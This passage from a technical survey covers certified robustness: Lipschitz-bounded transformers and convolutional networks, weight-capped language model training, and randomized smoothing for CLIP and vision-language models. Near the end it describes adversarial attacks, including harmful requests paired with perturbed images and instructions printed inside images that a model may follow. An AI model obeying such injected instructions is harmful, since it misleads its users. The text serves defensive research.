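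*LipNeXt* gives nearly the opposite explanation, that generated images help by preventing large networks from overfitting. Both explanations may be right at different network sizes, since a network with 83 million parameters could still be underfitting while one with several hundred million has begun to overfit.

### Lost normalization

Hu and colleagues name layer normalization as one of two main obstacles to Lipschitz transformers and cite earlier work in which removing it greatly reduced accuracy.

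Convolutional networks also had to give up normalization. LiResNet replaces it by multiplying each channel of the residual branch by a learned number and dividing the branch by the square root of the number of blocks. With 12 blocks, the branch starts at 29% of its usual strength. Transformers have workable replacements too, such as CenterNorm. Shi and colleagues' text classifier lost almost no clean accuracy when layer normalization's division by the standard deviation was removed.

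Layer normalization may also matter in another way. It fixes the length of the tokens, and the bound on dot-product attention grows with the square of that length. But the bound on a spatial MLP doesn't grow this way, and a transformer that uses one comes within 3.0 points of LiResNet on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Missing normalization therefore explains at most a small part of the gap for transformers with fixed mixing. It is unclear whether it hurts the OLSA transformer more.

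### Spatial priors and small datasets

A convolution is built to focus on nearby pixels and to treat every position the same way. A transformer must learn both assumptions from data, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. The last step of the controlled comparison gives a rough measure of this handicap. A spatial MLP with linear residual blocks has exact bounds, like LiResNet, but lacks both assumptions. Its deficit is moderate, at 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. The spatial MLP also shares one matrix of mixing weights among all channels, but this is probably not the reason for the deficit. When Hu and colleagues added spatial MLPs to LiResNet, using separate matrices for up to 32 groups of channels made little difference.

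Gupta and Verma's results in *CertViT* also suggest that weak spatial priors are not the main cause of the gap. Before any Lipschitz constraint, their transformer was less accurate than the small convolutional network by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.0 points on CIFAR-100, but 3.3 points more accurate on Tiny ImageNet. If weak spatial priors were the main cause, the certified gap should have been smallest on Tiny ImageNet. But the convolutional network certified 26.3% of that dataset and the transformer 2.3%, and this gap of 24.0 points is about as large as the one on CIFAR-10.

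### LipNeXt as a test

LipNeXt has neither attention nor learned spatial filters, so it can help show whether transformers trail because they use attention or because they lack convolution. The fairest comparison is with the Cholesky LiResNet, because LipNeXt uses the same EMMA loss and follows its training recipe. Without generated images, the LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certifies 71.2% of CIFAR-10 and 41.3% of CIFAR-100. The Cholesky LiResNet, with 83 million, certifies 69.8% and 40.2%, so learned spatial filters are evidently unnecessary. LipNeXt's far larger versions don't test this question, because their advantage could come from scale alone.

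LipNeXt still relies on spatial priors, although it shows that a certified network doesn't need trained convolution kernels. Its shifts move features between neighboring patches in the same way at every position, so the network still assumes locality and translation equivariance.

In an ablation with the shifts switched off, a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters can exchange almost no information between patches before the final pooling, yet it certifies 53.6% of CIFAR-10 and 32.0% of CIFAR-100. The OLSA transformer certifies 56.6% and 28.4%. The two networks differ greatly in size and training, so this doesn't prove that OLSA's attention is useless. But a transformer whose attention worked well under a Lipschitz limit should beat a network with almost no mixing between patches by a wide margin on both benchmarks.

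### Unequal effort

Several research groups have refined certified convolutional networks for years, while the OLSA result is a side experiment in a paper about a convolutional design. Differences in tuning can be large enough to affect the comparison.

For example, the gap between SLL and LiResNet layers mostly disappeared once the rest of the network and its training improved. In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues put SLL layers into their own architecture with 12 blocks and 512 channels and certified 59.5% of CIFAR-10, 7.4 points less than with their own layers. They concluded that SLL's better published result came mainly from its 236 million parameters. Two years later, Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison with dense layers at the end of the network, generated training images and a newer loss. SLL then reached 76.8% and the LiResNet layers 78.1%, a difference of 1.3 points.

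Transformers could adopt some of these improvements directly. The dense layers come after the network has merged the patches into a single vector, so they don't depend on how the patches exchanged information. In the Cholesky LiResNet, these layers and their orthogonal weights added 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, before the switch to better generated images. If the OLSA transformer gained as much, it would certify about 62%, still four points less than a LiResNet of the same depth and width without those layers.

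## What the results imply for certifying large pretrained models

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data, such as web text or captioned images, and then adapted to many tasks. Most are transformers with ordinary attention, and many have billions of parameters. Deterministic certificates exist only for much smaller models. GenBaB verified vision transformers of one or two layers. *CertViT* reported certificates for only the two smallest of its fourteen ImageNet models, and even those certificates are doubtful. Randomized smoothing has been applied to a model with 11 billion parameters. Developers could also limit a transformer's weights throughout pretraining, which would give the finished model a known Lipschitz bound.

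### Capping the weights at every step

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried this on language models. They limit every matrix again after each training step, whereas LipsFormer divided its matrices by their spectral norms only before training.

They also change the architecture. With N residual connections, each block computes

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,f(x),$$

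so a 1-Lipschitz branch f gives a 1-Lipschitz block. They divide GELU by its steepest slope and remove every layer normalization. Attention keeps its softmax over inner products, but the scores are divided by the head width d instead of √d, and the output by 3.

They measure a change by its effect on the worst-hit token, using the root mean square (RMS) of that token's numbers. In this norm, they prove, the output of attention moves at most

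$$\max\left(1,\; \|v\| \max(\|q\|, \|k\|)\right)$$

times as far as the queries, keys and values together. Here ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the RMS lengths of the longest query, key and value. The number of tokens doesn't appear, because each output is a weighted average and only the worst token counts. If no vector is longer than 1, the factor is 1. If all three lengths are 10, it is 100. The weight limits therefore have to keep the vectors short.

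The choice of optimizer affects how well such limits work. Muon, a recent optimizer, makes all the singular values of an update about equal, so one step adds at most the learning rate η to a matrix's spectral norm. Weight decay, which shrinks the matrix by a factor of 1 − λη at each step, then sets a firm ceiling. Growth and shrinkage balance when

$$w = w(1 - \lambda\eta) + \eta,$$

which gives a norm w of 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a matrix that starts below 10 stays there. AdamW, the usual optimizer, puts no such limit on the spectral norm of an update, so the same argument fails.

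Spectral normalization, an older method, scales down the whole matrix. With a limit of 1, singular values of 2 and 0.2 become 1 and 0.1, even though only the first exceeded the limit. Newhouse and colleagues' "soft cap" applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all the singular values at once. With α = 0.1, it shrinks a value of 1 by 2.7% and a value of 0.2 by less than 0.01%. In about 2,400 small training runs, Muon reached lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

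### From 2 to 10²⁶⁴

A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of characters in Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline that may have been poorly tuned.

The larger experiment trained a 145-million-parameter model on web text and started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly.

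| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | None | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |

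Matching the baseline took four times as much text and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. The calculation mistakenly divides the feed-forward bound by GELU's steepest slope, which the rescaled activation already accounts for, so the bound of 10 is about 6% too low. The LipsFormer figure uses the head width, 128, instead of the number of tokens in Qi and colleagues' formula, so it is too low for texts longer than 128 tokens.

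Attention accounts for most of the 264 powers of ten in the reported bound. If every matrix is at its limit of 16, the rules allow the largest token norm to grow about 47-fold per layer, reaching 10²⁰ after 12 layers. Each attention layer multiplies the bound by roughly the square of the token norm it receives. Applying this to all 24 residual blocks gives about 10²⁷⁴, close to the reported figure, and the squared norms account for about 220 of those 274 powers of ten. Yet the largest activation Newhouse and colleagues found in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

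The small activations also explain why these models could train without layer normalization. Layer normalization usually keeps activations from growing out of control, but here the weight limits did that. The same architecture diverged without those limits.

A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful certificate. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be at most about 10⁻²⁶³, while the smallest change to a pixel value in an ordinary digital image is 0.004. The bound also does not show that the model is fragile, since real inputs seem to stay far from the worst case.

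Even the bound of 10 has to be converted to l2, because it limits RMS lengths. For an image classifier with patches of 768 color values and 1,000 classes, it would correspond to an l2 bound of about 11.4, and a margin of 2.3 would be enough to certify a prediction at radius 36/255. A language model needs a larger margin because it chooses among far more outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000, certifying the next token against a change of 0.01 in RMS length requires a margin of 32, or odds of about 50 trillion to one over the runner-up. A sharper calculation could use the actual weights of the two competing tokens, as GloRo does for classes, and might reduce the required margin by a factor of several. But the model with the bound of 10 typically gives the correct token a probability of only 0.6%, so large margins are probably rare.

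Newhouse and colleagues report no certified accuracy, and they attacked only small CIFAR-10 classifiers without attention. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than one with a bound of 7,619, although both had about 45% accuracy without attack. It is still unknown whether a vision transformer trained this way, with a loss that rewards margins, could be given useful certificates.

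### Certificates for CLIP and similar encoders

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The user can change the classes at any time, but each change would normally require repeating the whole smoothing procedure.

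Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, avoid most of this work by storing the embeddings of the noisy copies, which don't depend on the captions, and comparing them with each new set of captions. On ImageNet, this made certification for new captions about 46 times faster. Storing 100,000 embeddings, each with 512 four-byte numbers, takes about 205 megabytes per image. Replacing the stored embeddings with a fitted normal distribution raised the speedup to 137 times, but the resulting radius is only an estimate.

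Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the embedding itself. They average the embeddings of many noisy copies and ask how far an attacker can turn this average away from the embedding of the clean image. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the noisy embeddings and the clean one, and let S = (1 + c)/2. The similarity then stays at or above 0.5 for every l2 change up to

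$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \Phi^{-1}(0.75)\right).$$

For σ = 0.5 and c = 0.9, R is 0.49.

The encoders stay frozen. A denoiser with about 10 million parameters cleans the noisy image, and a second small network corrects the embedding. Xia and colleagues trained both networks on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes. They tested them on 2,500 other images from the same classes, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives results for σ = 0.5. The last two columns show the percentage of images whose similarity provably stays above 0.5.

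| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with added networks | Radius 0.25 (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3 | 37.2 |
| SigLIP 2, So400m/14 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1 | 56.4 |
| EVA-CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0 | 22.0 |

A similarity of 0.5 allows the embedding to turn by 60 degrees, so these percentages aren't certified accuracy. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the right caption and 0.20 to the closest rival, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. By Xia and colleagues' formula for labels, the embedding must then keep a similarity of at least 0.987 to preserve the label. Certifying any radius would require c to exceed 0.987, but CLIP's average radius of 0.455 corresponds to a c of about 0.89. Counting votes is therefore likely to give larger radii for a fixed list of classes, but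 certifying the embedding has the advantage that several tasks can reuse the result.

The guarantee is also conservative. No CLIP or SigLIP 2 image fell below a similarity of 0.5 under attacks of length 1, about twice the average certified radius. Averaging over noise can make attacks harder to run, so weak attacks may explain part of this gap.

### Models that answer in text

A model that writes sentences rarely produces the same reply twice, so randomized smoothing has no label to count. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* uses a second language model to sort the replies into groups, such as harmful and harmless, or replies with the same meaning. For a robot, the possible actions can serve as the classes. Votes are then counted over these groups or actions as usual.

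The main test paired an image with harmful requests, such as instructions for robbing a bank, and certified that no small change to the image would turn the majority of replies from harmless to harmful. LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion parameters) generated the replies, and Gemma 2 (9 billion) judged them. With σ = 0.5, the average certified radius from 10,000 noisy copies of the image was similar to that of ordinary image classifiers. Using 100 copies roughly halved the radius and reduced certified accuracy by about 15%. The radius varied with sample size in much the same way for Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters).

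The theorem shows that an unknown error rate below one half can't make the certificate too large, but it makes the strong assumption that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Suppose 40% of replies are harmless and the judge misses 30% of the harmful ones but never makes the opposite mistake. It then calls 58% of the replies harmless, so the vote comes out harmless even though most replies are harmful. Without the assumption, the certificate securely covers only the judge's verdict.

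A majority is also a weak standard for safety. If 99% of the replies to the noisy image are harmless and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 1.16. But at a distance of 0.5, the harmless share could fall to 91%, so one reply in eleven might be harmful. The deployed system must therefore take the vote and return only a reply from the winning group.

*SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies the same kind of vote to medical questions about images, keeping the wording of the question fixed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certificates are best suited to single components such as image encoders, and that it is still difficult to certify how a model combines images and text, writes replies and follows instructions.

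### The price of one certificate

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 5 × 10¹¹ operations for a vision transformer with 1 billion parameters and 256 patches. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak, would need the following times.

| Noisy copies | Operations | Time for one certificate | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
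| 1 (no certificate) | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0.0013 seconds | 1 minute |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹³ | 0.13 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 13 seconds | 178 hours |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 128 seconds | 1,780 hours |

A denoiser would add to this. The last figure is close to one in *RRISE* (2026), which puts the processing time for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each at over 1,500 processor-hours.

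Generating text takes more computation. On four A100 processors, LLaVA needed 2.8 seconds for 100 copies and 38 seconds for 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take over six minutes and 100,000 about an hour. Adding processors shortens the wait because the copies are independent, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

So a developer can easily afford to certify a few thousand test images. Certifying every image that users send is much harder to justify.

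### Two routes to a certified foundation model

*LipNeXt* supports the case for deterministic certificates, since it gave up attention and kept gaining from greater width up to 2 billion parameters. More data should help as well. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and billions of captioned images are available. *LipNeXt* leaves training on such data for future work.

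A CLIP-style model seems a good candidate for this approach. If the captions are fixed, an attacker on the image can't affect the text encoder, which could remain an ordinary transformer. Only the image encoder needs a bound. Suppose it is L-Lipschitz, its output isn't rescaled to length 1, and the caption embeddings t have length 1. The certified radius against a rival caption k is then

$$\frac{a_y - a_k}{L\,\|t_y - t_k\|},$$

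where a is the inner product of the image embedding with each caption. With L = 1, a lead of 0.1 and captions with a similarity of 0.8, the radius is 0.158, more than 36/255. New captions would need no new passes through the image encoder. Rescaling the image embedding, as CLIP does, would complicate this, because dividing by a short length magnifies small changes.

This plan requires a new pretraining run and may produce a weaker model. At a radius of 1, the largest LipNeXt certifies less than half as much of ImageNet as the smoothed transformer of Carlini and colleagues. The plan also covers only the encoder. A model that writes replies feeds the image tokens into a language model with attention, so the bound would have to cover that model too.

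Smoothing has the advantage of working on existing models, whereas no deterministic method described here gives a useful certificate for a complete pretrained attention model of this size. No theorem rules out a good bound around one particular image, but Ataei's certificate is already slow to compute for a single attention head.

The statistical nature of smoothing is a smaller drawback than the computation it requires. With 10,000 copies, raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% reduces the largest possible radius by only 7%. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. After the transformation Φ⁻¹, each smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any underlying network. Smoothing therefore provides the small Lipschitz constant that attention lacks, but it requires evaluating the network many times.

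Smoothing is therefore the realistic choice for existing models. A Lipschitz-bounded network without attention is worth trying at scale for new image encoders, especially where each prediction must be certified quickly.

### What a small pixel ball leaves out

Both routes mostly certify a model against small pixel changes to one image, but an attacker who can edit the image freely has no reason to keep the changes small. Printing an instruction in black letters on a white background might change 1% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image from one extreme to the other, an l2 distance of about 39. That is nearly 80 times a radius of 0.5. A model that reads text in images may still follow the instruction, even though the letters are plainly visible.

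If a certificate covers a total l2 change of up to R across m images, it covers a change of only up to R/√m in each when an attacker alters them all equally. For 16 video frames and R = 0.5, that is 0.125 per frame. Certifying each frame separately doesn't solve this when the model's answer depends on all the frames together.

Ordinary variation in a scene also falls outside the ball. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) use a formula for the model's decision boundary to certify how far properties such as shape, size and style can change before the predicted class does. This is a more natural question than how far the pixels can change, but the certificate depends on how well the model's internal representation captures the property.

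Text needs a different measure of distance, because changing one word can reverse a request and text has no equivalent of faint noise. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that certifies text classifiers against a number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, using a Lipschitz bound and a single forward pass. For models that generate text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* calls the choice of a suitable distribution of noisy prompts an open problem. Its certificates keep the prompt fixed, so they do not cover an attacker who rewords the request, even if the image is unchanged.
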